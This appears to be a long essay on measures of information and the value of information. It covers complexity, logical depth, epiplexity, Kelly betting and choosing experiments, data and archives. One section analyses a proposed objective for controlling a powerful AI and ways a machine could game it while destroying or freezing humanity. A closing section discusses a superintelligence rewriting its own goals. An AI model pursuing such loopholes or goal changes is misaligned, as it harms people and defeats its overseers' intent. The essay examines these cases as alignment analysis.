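A third way to measure information is by how much it takes to produce an object from what already exists, regardless of the agent's beliefs. On this view, information lies in the object itself. A new novel adds a lot of information to a library that holds nothing like it, while a second copy adds almost none, whatever the readers already know.

### The shortest program

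The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. The object has to be a string of symbols, so a molecule or a picture needs a digital description first. In Python, for example, the 16-character program print('0'*10**6) outputs a million zeros. At 8 bits per character, the complexity of a million zeros in Python is therefore at most 128 bits.

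A program that can read another object, y, may be able to output x with much less code. The smallest number of bits that such a program needs is called the conditional complexity, or K(x|y). A human genome has about 3 billion letters and takes about 6 billion bits to store at 2 bits per letter. Two people's genomes typically differ at 4 or 5 million places, and listing the differences takes roughly 12 bits each. A program that can read one person's genome therefore needs only about 60 million bits, 1% of the full size, to output another's.

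The two conditional complexities of a pair of objects can be very different. Suppose the treasure is at site A and the agent keeps a log of 1,000 readings from the detector that is right 80% of the time. A program that outputs the log needs about 722 bits, and knowing the site hardly shortens it, so K(log|site) is about 722 bits. But a tiny program can read the log, count which letter is more common and output the site, so K(site|log) is close to 0.

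*Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 1998) measures how far apart two objects, x and y, are with a single number: the length of the shortest program that computes x from y and also y from x. Conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes one object from the other. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) explains that measuring it in only one direction is not enough, because a very short program can turn a long random file into an empty one, even though the two files are not similar.

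Adding both conditional complexities can count the same information twice. Suppose x and y are unrelated strings of a million coin flips. A third string with a 1 wherever they differ turns either into the other, so one program of about a million bits can convert in both directions, while the sum of the two complexities is about two million. Bennett and colleagues proved that the distance equals the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x), up to a logarithmic term, which for strings of this length is on the order of 20 bits. *Information Distance Revisited* (2018) shows that the match is even closer unless the distance is very small.

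By this measure, the log is 722 bits away from the answer to the treasure hunt, although it contains the answer. Information distance measures how different two objects are, but not how useful one is for finding the other.

### Language and computability

The complexity of an object x depends on the programming language. But anyone can run a Python program on another system by adding a Python interpreter, so the complexities of x in two languages differ by at most a constant, which depends on the languages and not on x. The choice of language hardly matters for objects much larger than the interpreter. For small objects, it can determine which of two is more complex, because a designer can always create a language in which one symbol stands for a chosen string. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether "A" or "B" is the more complex answer to the treasure hunt.

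No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could, and that it was 50,000 bits long. A slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings in order and output the first whose K is above a million bits. But that string's K can't be more than the length of the program that outputs it, which is far less than a million bits.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a related theorem that for any formal system, there is a number L such that no proof in the system can show that a specific string has a complexity above L, even though nearly all strings do. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that L is often no more than a few thousand bits.

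Upper limits are much easier to find. A compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is a program for the original file, so K is at most their combined length. General-purpose compressors such as gzip exploit repeated passages, and neural networks that predict the next symbol can exploit subtler patterns. But a file that a compressor fails to shrink may still have a short program, as the digits of pi do.

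### Keeping noise out

Four strings of about a million bits can differ in complexity: a million zeros, a million coin flips, the first million binary digits of pi, and 500,000 letters of a bacterial genome. A Python program of a couple of hundred characters can calculate the digits of pi, so their complexity is below 2,000 bits. Compressors usually shorten bacterial DNA only modestly. The coin flips almost certainly have the highest complexity, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in a million of these strings can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

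An agent that measured its gains by the conditional complexity of each new object given everything in its memory would therefore score highest by filling its memory with the results of coin flips, which is another instance of the noisy-television problem.

Charles Bennett proposed logical depth in 1988 to measure the work that went into an object. An object's logical depth is the time that the shortest, or nearly shortest, programs take to output it. Bennett allowed for slightly longer programs because a few extra bits can sometimes save a lot of time. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. Coin flips are also shallow because their shortest program contains the flips and prints them. Pi is deeper because a program has to calculate the digits, but good methods for calculating them are short and fast. A much deeper string might list the answers to a long series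 of hard logic puzzles, which a short program could find only by trying every combination.

Bennett also proved that a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one (the "slow growth law"). Depth is therefore evidence of a long history. A genome seems likely to be deep, because natural selection has shaped it over billions of years, but nobody can show that it is. A program that reproduced the genome by simulating evolution would need to include the accidents that affected the result. If the accidents took more bits than the genome's letters, the shortest program would just print the letters, and the genome would be shallow.

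Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the same year, separates an object's structure from its noise. In one version, a description of x has two parts: a set S of similar strings, and the information needed to pick x out of S. The sophistication of x is the complexity of the simplest set in which x looks like a random member:

sophistication(x) = smallest K(S) for which K(x|S) > log2(number of strings in S) − c

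Here c is a small allowance. The set of all million-bit strings is very easy to describe, and the coin flips are a random member of it, so their sophistication is close to 0. The simplest suitable set for pi contains only pi, and a short program describes it.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | At most 128 bits | Very low | Very low |
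| A million coin flips | About 1,000,000 bits | Very low | Very low |
| Pi | Below 2,000 bits | Moderate | Low |
| Genome | Probably a little below 1,000,000 bits | Probably highest | Unknown |

Objects with high sophistication are surprisingly hard to find. Chaitin's theorem implies that nobody can prove that a particular string has sophistication above a certain limit. Finzi and colleagues also point out that many objects that look complex have simple descriptions if computing time is unlimited. For example, two fluids form elaborate swirls when they mix, but a program containing the laws of physics and some random starting data could reproduce them. By the same argument, a genome might have low sophistication.

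Bloem and colleagues argue in *Two Problems for Sophistication* that many proposed definitions of sophistication are unsound and that measuring it objectively may be impossible. That would be a serious problem for an agent whose goal was to maximise it.

### Counting building steps

Assembly theory, which the chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker developed with colleagues, measures an object by its assembly index, the smallest number of joins needed to build it from basic parts if the builder can reuse anything it has already made. The word BANANA has an index of 4: join N and A, join two copies of NA, join B and A, and then join BA to NANA. A million zeros need at most 25 joins, because the builder can keep doubling a string of zeros.

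A sequence of a million coin flips takes tens of thousands of joins to build, so random noise also has a high index. Assembly theory therefore counts copies as well. A complicated random object could appear once by chance, but many identical copies suggest that something is making them. Cronin and his colleagues estimate the index of molecules in the laboratory, and have proposed that abundant molecules with an index above about 15 are a sign of life.

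Hector Zenil and other critics argue that the index is essentially a form of data compression and does no better than older compression methods at distinguishing biological molecules. Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated that some molecular structures in minerals could exceed the threshold without life. Supporters reply that the theory is about how physical objects came to exist, not about the shortest computer code. A molecule's building steps are indeed different from a program, but that doesn't show that counting them measures information better.

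### An objective based on human history

In 2014, Sebastian Benthall used logical depth in a proposal for controlling a very powerful AI. After hearing Bostrom speak, he asked readers of the forum LessWrong what goal would stop a machine extremely good at achieving its goals from ending human history. He suggested rewarding the machine for continuing the computation that humanity began.

Benthall first proposed that the machine should maximise D(u|h) / D(u), where u is a future state of the universe, h is a record of humanity at the time the machine starts, D(u) is the depth of u, and D(u|h) is the depth of u for programs that can read h. This ratio wrongly favours futures that don't build on human history. Suppose a future takes 100 units of computing time to produce from scratch, but only 40 with the record of humanity, because it builds on human history. Its score is 0.4. If the machine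 instead destroys humanity and builds something unrelated of the same depth, the record doesn't help, and the score rises to 1.

Benthall realised during the discussion that he had the formula wrong, and a later post reversed it:

g(u) = D(u) − D(u|h)

Now the future that builds on human history scores 60 and the unrelated one scores 0. Benthall claimed only that this objective would preserve humanity, not that it would create a good world. He also suggested averaging over many programs instead of using only the fastest, so that more of the processes in human life would count.

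One commenter objected that the machine could repeatedly scramble the record of humanity with a hash function, which turns data into random-looking digits, and fill the universe with the output. This output would be easier to compute with the record than without it, but nobody would need to be alive. Benthall replied that repeating a single result would limit the universe's depth. Another commenter imagined a machine that put people in stasis and superheated the moon. Benthall replied that heat adds randomness, not depth, but he accepted that freezing humanity and building an elaborate fractal would score better.

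These objections are stronger than his replies suggest. As Benthall roughly noted, having the record cannot save more computing time than it takes to produce the record. So g(u) cannot be much higher than D(h), however well the future goes. A universe containing only a complete archive of humanity would already reach that limit, because the archive has depth D(h) when computed from scratch and almost none if the machine can copy it. The objective therefore gives the machine no reason to prefer living people to the archive.

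Other commenters thought that the proposal depended mostly on h. If programmers could specify everything that mattered about humanity, they could simply tell the machine to preserve it. Benthall answered that it would be easier to record everything that might matter than to identify what was essential. That is a fair reply about collecting the data, but the machine still needs a definition of what counts as preserving people. Another commenter feared that people might end up drugged in pods. Benthall replied that human choices are computationally deep, so the objective should favour them, but he admitted that he had not yet argued for this.

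### Whether computation can create information

Benthall's proposal assumes that running a process for longer can produce something valuable, even if the process is deterministic. Kolmogorov complexity gives almost no credit for this. If a program f turns x into f(x), then:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + a constant

Anyone with x and a program for f can compute f(x), so describing f(x) takes no more bits than describing x and the program. A deterministic process cannot increase Shannon entropy either. But AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, ended up with megabytes of knowledge about strategy that was new to human players. Finzi and colleagues argue that the classical measures leave out this knowledge because they assume an observer with unlimited computing time.

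Their alternative starts with an observer that has a time limit T. The observer uses the program P that runs within the limit and gives the smallest total for:

length of P + average surprisal of the data under P

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and its average surprisal is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is meant to measure the structure in the data, while time-bounded entropy is meant to measure what still looks like noise. Suppose a program that treats the detector's readings as fair coin flips is 100 bits long, and one that uses the 80% accuracy is 110 bits long. For a log of 1,000 readings, length plus average surprisal comes to 1,100 bits for the first program and about 832 for the second. If no other program does better, the log has an epiplexity of 110 bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 722 bits.

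A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin flips. If it expands 256 bits into a million, the output's Shannon entropy is still at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to fast programs, such outputs have almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity, so nearly all the information the computation creates for that observer is noise. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

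### Structure from simple rules

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether computation could also create structure. Each automaton consists of a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and one of 256 possible rules for updating every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. They ran three of these rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, and trained language models on 100 million tokens (units of data) to predict the last row from the first.

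Rule 15 makes simple repeating patterns, which the models learned quickly, so it produced little epiplexity or entropy. The models made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked entirely random. Rule 54 produced a lot of structure and some noise, and the models kept improving as they trained. All three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, so neither program length nor computing time alone determines how much there is to learn.

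The amount of structure also depends on the observer. Under rule 54, groups of cells travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A model that lacks the computing power to simulate every step can learn to recognise these "gliders" and predict their collisions. When Finzi and colleagues gave models more computing time, epiplexity rose at first. It then dropped abruptly when models that worked through the intermediate rows became better at the task, probably because they had found the short rule itself. By this measure, a more powerful observer can find less structure in the same data. The researchers expect this to be unusual for natural data, because simulating the natural world from basic physics would take an impossible amount of computation.

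An informal explainer, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, gives a similar example from mathematics. A short program could generate every theorem that the proof-checking software Lean accepts by trying every possible text. But a learner with limited time would need many mathematical ideas to predict what those theorems look like.

The order of the data matters. When Finzi and colleagues gave models chess games with the final position before the moves, epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were both higher than when the moves came first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder and seems to require a better understanding of the board. After further training, models given the position first solved chess puzzles about as well as the others, but were significantly more accurate at judging which player was ahead.

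The researchers also compared text, chess games and small images, using models with up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least, and over 99% of the information in the images looked random. This is consistent with training on text being broadly useful, but the comparison covers only three kinds of data and does not show that epiplexity is the reason.

### What epiplexity can and cannot measure

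All these results are estimates, because nobody can search every possible program. The simpler method adds up how much worse a model predicts during training than at the end. The total is small for pure noise, because the model never improves, and for simple data, because it improves almost at once. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not rigorous. A second method trains a "student" model on data from a "teacher" and adds up the divergence between their predictions. It gives an explicit code for the student, but takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method's estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in a similar order, so the rankings are more reliable than the numbers.

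The theory guarantees less than the experiments suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, there are sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is only about 20 for a million bits. They also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

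*Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method gives a low-compute signal that could directly guide a model at each training step. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures how much structure is available, but not the resources that learning it irreversibly uses up. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) still uses epiplexity to study language models that learn from data they generate themselves.

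It is also debatable whether computation creates the structure. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the milder claim that deterministic processes can make hidden structure explicit for observers with limited computation, without increasing entropy or Kolmogorov complexity. The disagreement is largely about words. AlphaZero's knowledge of chess followed from the rules, but nobody could have used it until a program computed it. This also counts against the claim that an AI would learn nothing from complexity it had simulated itself.

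However, an AI that wrote a simulation would already have its code, and *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner has the code. But the learner can use the code in place of learning only if it has enough compute to run it. The number that identifies rule 54 fits in 8 bits, but a learner that knew the number and couldn't run the rule for enough steps would still have to discover how the gliders collide.

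## Which measure to use when a choice has to be made

A learner that works out how the gliders collide has found real structure, but the discovery is useful only if one of the learner's decisions depends on it. Surprise, change in belief and difficulty of construction are all measured without reference to the agent's goals, and the treasure hunt shows how much that matters.

Suppose the agent's first reading was "A". It is now 80% sure of site A and expects 80 units from digging there. A second reading will be "A" with probability 0.68, which would make it 94.1% sure, or "B" with probability 0.32, which would only bring the two sites level. The entropy of the agent's beliefs is 0.722 bits now and would average 0.68 × 0.323 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.539 bits afterwards, so the second reading provides about 0.18 bits about the site. The agent's expected utility after taking it is:

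0.68 × 94.1 + 0.32 × 50 = 80

This is what the agent expected anyway, so the reading is worth nothing.

Two further readings are worth having because both might be "B". That happens with probability 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 and makes site B 80% likely, so the agent switches to B and expects 80 units instead of 20. The two readings therefore raise the expected payoff by 0.16 × 60 = 9.6 units, from 80 to 89.6.

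The same thing happens in longer series that start from an even prior:

| Reading | Information added about the site (bits) | Expected utility added (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.278 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.073 | 4.6 |

After an odd number of readings, one site is always ahead, so the next reading can produce a tie but cannot put the other site ahead. The number of bits declines smoothly and does not reflect this.

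### When a little information is worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the conditions: there are finitely many possible states and readings, and as the amount of information rises from zero, the probabilities of the readings change smoothly and the agent's best action does not jump.

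The usual intuition is that each action is best over a range of beliefs, so weak evidence doesn't change which action is best. An agent that is 80% sure of site A gains no utility from a detector that is right 80% of the time or less. A detector that is right 70% of the time would give it 0.077 bits of information but no utility. One that is right 90% of the time would give it 0.358 bits and 10 units of utility.

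Free information never hurts an agent that meets the conditions of Good's theorem. So if the first small amount is worthless but a larger amount is valuable, returns must increase at some point. Chade and Schlee list several consequences, including that agents will not buy small quantities of information and that their demand will jump as the price falls. Such a jump occurs in the treasure hunt, where the agent that is 80% sure should take no readings if each uses up 7.3 units. If each uses up 7.2 units, it should keep taking readings until one site is two ahead, which takes 1.94 readings on average.

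The result fails for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions. With an even prior, a detector that is right 51% of the time provides only 0.0003 bits, but it is worth 1 unit because it raises the agent's chance of finding the treasure from 50% to 51%. Chade and Schlee explain that if two actions are equally good initially, a tiny change in belief can decide between them. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition that depends only on the source. Roughly, the first small amount of information is worth nothing to any agent if the source moves beliefs slowly enough as the amount rises from zero, but it has value for some agent if beliefs move faster than that.

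The value of a given amount of information also depends on which source the agent gets it from. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by how far it is expected to move the agent's beliefs. If the agent gets the best source that provides a given amount, value never shows increasing returns, and even the first small amount is worth something. If it gets the worst such source, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

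For example, an alarm might never sound when the treasure is at A and sound 35% of the time when it is at B. An agent that is 80% sure of A would get slightly less information from this alarm than from a second reading, 0.179 bits against 0.182. But most of that information comes from the rare cases when the alarm sounds. This happens in 7 hunts out of 100, and the agent then digs at B instead of A, so the alarm is worth 7 units.

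### Bits about the wrong thing

Now suppose that each treasure has a ten-bit serial number, with all 1,024 numbers equally likely at either site, and that a second device reads the number perfectly. The reading has a surprisal of 10 bits. If the agent's questions include the serial number, the information gain is also 10 bits, and a program that reproduces the reading from everything in the agent's memory will usually need about 10 bits as well. This device scores far higher than the detector on all three measures, but it has no value to an agent that wants to know where to dig.

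But if the agent also had a register listing the site of every serial number, the same ten bits would reveal the treasure's location and be worth 50 units. So the value of information depends on what else the agent knows as well as what it wants.

Bits do set an upper limit on value if the agent counts only bits about whatever determines its payoff, and knows how much is at stake:

value of information ≤ (highest utility − lowest utility) × square root of (0.347 × mutual information)

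This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ when the divergence between them is small. The limit is 31 units for the first detector reading, whose true value is 30, and 25 units for the second, whose true value is 0. The serial number provides no bits about the site, so without the register its limit is 0. A low count of relevant bits can therefore rule out a large benefit if the stakes are modest, but a high count does not guarantee any benefit.

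### The gambler who can use every bit

For some agents, the value of information matches its amount in bits exactly. Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) describes a gambler who hears results over a private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. With even odds and a perfect wire, he can double his money every time.

If the wire is right only 80% of the time, he would maximise his expected capital by betting everything on every message, but a single mistake would ruin him. After 100 such bets his expected capital would be about 10^20 times what he started with, and his chance of having any money at all would be about 1 in 5 billion. Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f of his capital each time. In the long run the number of times his capital doubles per bet is:

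growth rate = 0.8 × log2(1 + f) + 0.2 × log2(1 − f)

The best fraction is 0.6, which gives a growth rate of 0.278. This rate equals the mutual information between a detector reading and the site. If he wins 80 bets out of 100, his capital grows by a factor of more than 200 million.

A second reading on each hunt would raise this gambler's growth rate by 0.182, but it is worth nothing to the agent that digs. The gambler would stake 88% of his capital if the two readings agreed and nothing if they disagreed. He can use any change in his beliefs because he can vary his stake, while the digging agent can only choose whether to switch sites.

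Kelly made clear that this case is special because the gambler must be able to reinvest his winnings and vary his stakes. If his wife lets him bet only one dollar a week and he cannot reinvest, he should maximise his expected winnings on each bet. With even odds, he then wins an average of 0.60 dollars a week whether he has one reading or two, so the second reading is worthless to him too.

The match still holds under some changes. If the odds are unfair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the wire still raises the best possible growth rate by the mutual information. *The Efficiency of Investment Information* (Erkip and Cover, 1998) reports Barron and Cover's result that, for investments in general, the mutual information is an upper limit on the improvement. But Kelly noted that engineers had been designing radar detectors to transmit as many bits as possible, and he thought this was unjustified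 without further analysis. A radar operator deciding whether to raise the alarm is more like the digging agent than the gambler.

### What a sensor can add to control

Engineers have found another setting in which bits limit what an agent can do. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treat control as the removal of entropy. A thermostat, for example, turns a wide range of possible room temperatures into a narrow one. They compare a controller that acts without looking, like a hand brake, with one that measures the system first:

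entropy removed after looking ≤ the most that any action could remove without looking + mutual information between the controller and the system

Each bit that the controller observes lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without looking. The proof treats a controller that has taken a reading as one that acts without looking but begins with better beliefs. From that point, it can remove no more entropy than the best action could remove without looking. Averaging over the possible readings gives the limit.

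In the treasure hunt, suppose the agent wants the treasure to be at site A and can either leave the sites alone or swap their contents. Without the detector, the treasure has a 50% chance of being at A whichever action the agent takes. If the agent swaps whenever the detector reads "B", the treasure ends up at A 80% of the time. The entropy of its final location falls from 1 bit to 0.722 bits. This reduction of 0.278 bits equals the information the detector provided.

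A controller can also fail to use all the information its sensor provides. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that corrects an error using a noisy measurement. If the noise is as large as the error, correcting by the full measured amount removes no entropy, because it replaces the original error with an equally large one from the measurement. Correcting by half the measured amount removes half a bit of entropy, which is all the information the sensor provides.

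Entropy measures how firmly the controller fixes the result, whether or not it is the desired one. If the agent instead swapped the sites after a reading of "A", it would remove just as much entropy but usually put the treasure in the wrong place. The limit also covers only a single round of measuring and acting. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes the version for several rounds as very weak. That version leaves out the links between earlier measurements and the current action, so it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. The approach still has practical uses. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) builds on it to reduce drag in turbulent flow along a wall.

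### How much can one observed bit unlock?

John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, asked a broader version of the question on the forum LessWrong: how many bits of optimisation can one bit of observation unlock? He imagined giving an agent a random goal to steer the world towards, and measured its optimisation by how much someone could learn about the goal from the result. For example, an agent that can bring about whichever of eight outcomes it was told to aim for performs 3 bits of optimisation. Wentworth conjectured that observing n extra bits could add at most n bits of optimisation.

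The conjecture turned out to be false. Suppose an agent can write a message of a million bits into the world, but only if it enters the right 50-bit password. An agent that has to guess almost never succeeds, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average, while an agent that has seen the password controls a million bits. Wentworth said that a reader's attempted counterexamples helped him find this one.

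There is no upper limit on how many bits of control one observed bit can unlock. If the password were a single bit, guessing would work half the time and give the agent about 500,000 bits of control. Seeing that bit would add about 500,000 more, and a longer message would increase the gain. dr s (2023) also concludes that one bit can unlock "arbitrarily many" in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, using a similar rule about matching the start of an action to an observation.

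Touchette and Lloyd's limit still holds because they define what a controller can do without looking as the largest reduction in entropy it can achieve from any starting situation. That includes a situation in which the password is fixed and the controller happens to enter it, so this term already counts the million bits.

One reader objected that passwords are artificial, and that if the world in general worked like this it would contain magic. Someone else replied that a few bits often have enormous effects. For example, knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process lets people make food and explosives on a vast scale. Another reader pointed out that building such a powerful switch first takes a great deal of work. That is true, but it doesn't help an agent judge what is worth finding out. Much of the world around a capable agent consists of locks, accounts and machines that people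 have built so that a small input has a large effect.

### Choosing an experiment

Suppose a health service can afford only one of two studies, each of which would settle its question. One would show which of two treatments is better for a rare disease with 100 patients, where the evidence is evenly balanced. The other would show whether the standard treatment for a common disease with 100,000 patients is better than the alternative. Doctors are already 90% sure that it is. For either disease, a patient who gets the worse treatment loses one year of healthy life.

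The study of the rare disease provides 1 bit and the study of the common disease 0.469 bits, so a funder that maximised expected information gain would choose the rare disease study. But that study would save 0.5 × 100 = 50 years of healthy life on average, while the other would save 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000. Health economists call these figures the expected value of perfect information. A real trial leaves some doubt, so they calculate its expected value of sample information in the same way, by working out what the service would do after each possible result.

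The other measures would mislead the funder. A funder who went by surprise would favour a badly controlled trial with very few patients, because its result is the hardest to predict. One who went by the length of the shortest description would favour whichever trial records the most irregular data, such as second-by-second heart traces from every patient.

Expected information gain is a better guide when nobody can list the decisions that will depend on the answer. A laboratory that measures the melting point of a new material does not know who will use the result or for what. Lindley proposed the measure for roughly this purpose. The laboratory still has to decide which quantities are worth knowing, because learning a sample's serial number also counts as gaining information.

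Small trials are a practical case of Radner and Stiglitz's result. If doctors are 90% sure of a treatment, a trial too small to change their minds is worth nothing for that decision, even though it provides some information. Several small trials together might change their minds, as two readings of "B" would in the treasure hunt. A funder that judged each trial separately by its value for the decision would reject them all, while one that counted bits would accept the first but might never pay for the others.

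### Deciding when to stop

An agent should stop gathering information when no plan for gathering more is worth what it would use up. A stopping rule based on bits can make it stop too early or too late. If the agent stopped when the next reading offered less than 0.2 bits, it would end the treasure hunt after one reading, although two more could add 9.6 units. If the threshold were 0.01 bits, it could continue too long. Once site A is three readings ahead, the next reading still offers about 0.018 bits, so the agent would take it even if each reading used up 2 units, although a perfect answer would then be worth only 1.5 units.

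If the agent measured information by surprise, it would never stop taking readings, because each new reading has an average surprisal of at least 0.72 bits. For the same reason, the shortest description of its log would keep growing by at least that much per reading on average.

Judging information by its returns so far can also be a mistake. If an agent has one attempt to open a safe that contains 1,024 units and has a code of ten binary digits, each digit it learns provides 1 bit and doubles its chance of success. The first five digits raise the expected payoff from 1 unit to 32, and the last five raise it from 32 to 1,024. An agent that stopped after five digits because the returns had been small would miss almost all of the value.

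The safe is an extreme case, but Chade and Schlee give an example with an ordinary payoff function in which the value of information also rises at an increasing rate as the sample grows. But they also cite a result by Moscarini and Smith that the value of an extra observation must eventually fall if the observations are independent repetitions of one experiment.

The agent can often easily check whether a perfect answer would be worth less than the resources the next observation would use. If so, it can stop without considering any plans. Otherwise, it has to look several steps ahead.

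### Choosing data to train a model on

Suppose a hospital wants a model to predict which patients will need to come back, and can afford to train it on one more dataset. It tries a small sample of each candidate and measures the model's average surprisal on new items from the same source. These figures are invented:

| Dataset | Surprisal before training (bits per item) | Surprisal after training (bits per item) | Fall in errors about returning patients |
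|---|---|---|---|
| Random decimal digits | 3.3 | 3.3 | None |
| Chess moves | 2.5 | 1.5 | None |
| Records from another hospital | 0.9 | 0.7 | 5% |
| A second copy of the hospital's own records | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |

A developer who chose the most surprising data would train the model on random digits or, in practice, on typing errors and wrong labels, which are also hard to predict. Learning progress rules out the digits but favours chess, and epiplexity probably would too, because both measure how much the model can learn from the data, whether or not the model needs to know it. The hospital should use the measure in the last column and choose the other hospital's records.

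When a model is general-purpose, though, nobody can fill in that column for every future use. Learnable structure is a more sensible guide, especially together with tests on a broad range of tasks. Chess might reasonably be part of the training data, but random digits would not be.

Kelly's gambler helps to explain why developers usually train language models to reduce surprisal. A model that gives probabilities for the next word is much like a gambler dividing his capital among the possible words. Each bit of surprisal avoided would leave him with twice as much money as he would otherwise have had, so every improvement in the probabilities counts. A hospital that phones only patients whose risk is above 50% is more like the digging agent. If its model correctly raises a patient's estimated risk from 10% to 20%, the model's surprisal falls on average, but the hospital still doesn't phone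 that patient. Low surprisal is therefore a good aim for a model with many unknown uses, but an unreliable sign of how useful the model will be for one particular decision.

### Choosing what to keep

An archive that is running out of space cannot easily undo its choices about what to keep, and it has to serve people whose questions can't be known yet. Measures based on construction are the most useful here because they show what someone could rebuild from whatever remains.

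Conditional complexity identifies duplicates and near-duplicates. For example, an archive with space for two full human genomes could instead store one in full and only the differences for about 100 other people. Logical depth flags things that are short to describe but slow to produce. The archive can throw away a printed table of square roots, because any computer can print another. It should be more careful about discarding the result of a year's calculation on a supercomputer, even if a short program would eventually reproduce it.

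Neither measure shows whether anyone will want the material. A recording of static cannot be rebuilt from other material, so conditional complexity ranks it above almost everything else of the same length, and surprise ranks it highly too. Information gain about present questions avoids this problem, but an archive that relies on it would discard material that would have answered later questions. For example, people who collected birds' eggs before the late 1940s could not have had pesticides like DDT in mind. In 1967 the ecologist Derek Ratcliffe used eggs from old collections to show that the shells of British peregrine falcons had become thinner in the late 1940s, when farmers began to use DDT.

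Scoring items one at a time can also go wrong. Suppose the treasure is equally likely to be at site A, labeled 0, or site B, labeled 1. One page contains a random binary digit, and another contains a 0 if that digit matches the label of the treasure's site and a 1 if it doesn't. Either page alone provides 0 bits about the site, but together they provide the full bit. An archivist who judged each page by information gain, or by its value for finding the treasure, would throw both away. An archivist who judged by conditional complexity would keep both, since neither page helps to reconstruct the other.

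But the same archivist would also keep a page of meaningless coin flips, and might be right to, because nobody can tell from random-looking digits whether they are noise or half of a message whose other half is elsewhere. An archive can use the construction measures to identify what it could rebuild and can therefore safely discard. For the rest, it has to estimate which kinds of questions people are likely to ask, and give extra weight to things that can answer many of them. A seed or a preserved animal usually does better by that standard than a written description of it, because a later scientist can examine it for something nobody thought to write down. Living things, including people, can also keep producing material that no archive has recorded.

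## Whether an AI would want information for its own sake

An archivist who keeps a seed for questions nobody has asked yet values information without knowing what it is for. People often do the same because they are curious and enjoy finding things out. An AI with information as a final goal might keep investigating long after it had learned everything its other goals required. Elon Musk's proposal for a curious AI depends on building an AI with this final goal.

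### Curiosity and calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence without curiosity would have no reason to give itself any. They accept that every capable mind has to investigate unfamiliar things. The emotion of curiosity drives people to do this, and people also enjoy satisfying it, approve of that enjoyment, and may even feel some kinship with a raccoon that fiddles with a sealed container. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind can seek information without delighting in discovery, by estimating what a piece of information would be worth and then going to get it.

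They compare giving an AI curiosity to giving people a pill that makes them love opening car doors. People already open car doors to get into cars, so the pill wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries, and someone who became addicted to opening the door might do it all day without going anywhere. Similarly, a chess player protects pawns when this helps win the game, and would probably play worse after becoming fond of them.

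An AI could foresee that it would enjoy being curious, but that gives it a reason to become curious only if it already wants enjoyment. Suppose an AI wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, it would never want to change back. But it can also predict that it would then use some resources for happiness and make fewer cubes, so it leaves itself as it is. A taste for discovery would likewise reduce the number of cubes whenever it led to research that didn't help make them.

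This seems right for an AI that already estimates the value of information well. By the same reasoning, though, an AI that starts out curious has a reason to stay curious. Yudkowsky and Soares think such an AI might well replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. But if it wants discoveries for their own sake, the replacement would probably lead to fewer of them, so it has the same reason to refuse as the cube-maker has to refuse happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they expect pressure towards efficiency only if the AI doesn't prefer the emotional way of investigating. Whether an advanced AI is curious may therefore depend largely on whether its training made it curious.

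### When nobody can foresee the benefit

The best argument for a general drive to learn begins with discoveries that an agent would miss if it investigated only what it calculated to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt, with no reason to think it matters, and finds buried treasure. The value of information is hard to calculate in the usual way here because the agent can't list what digging might reveal.

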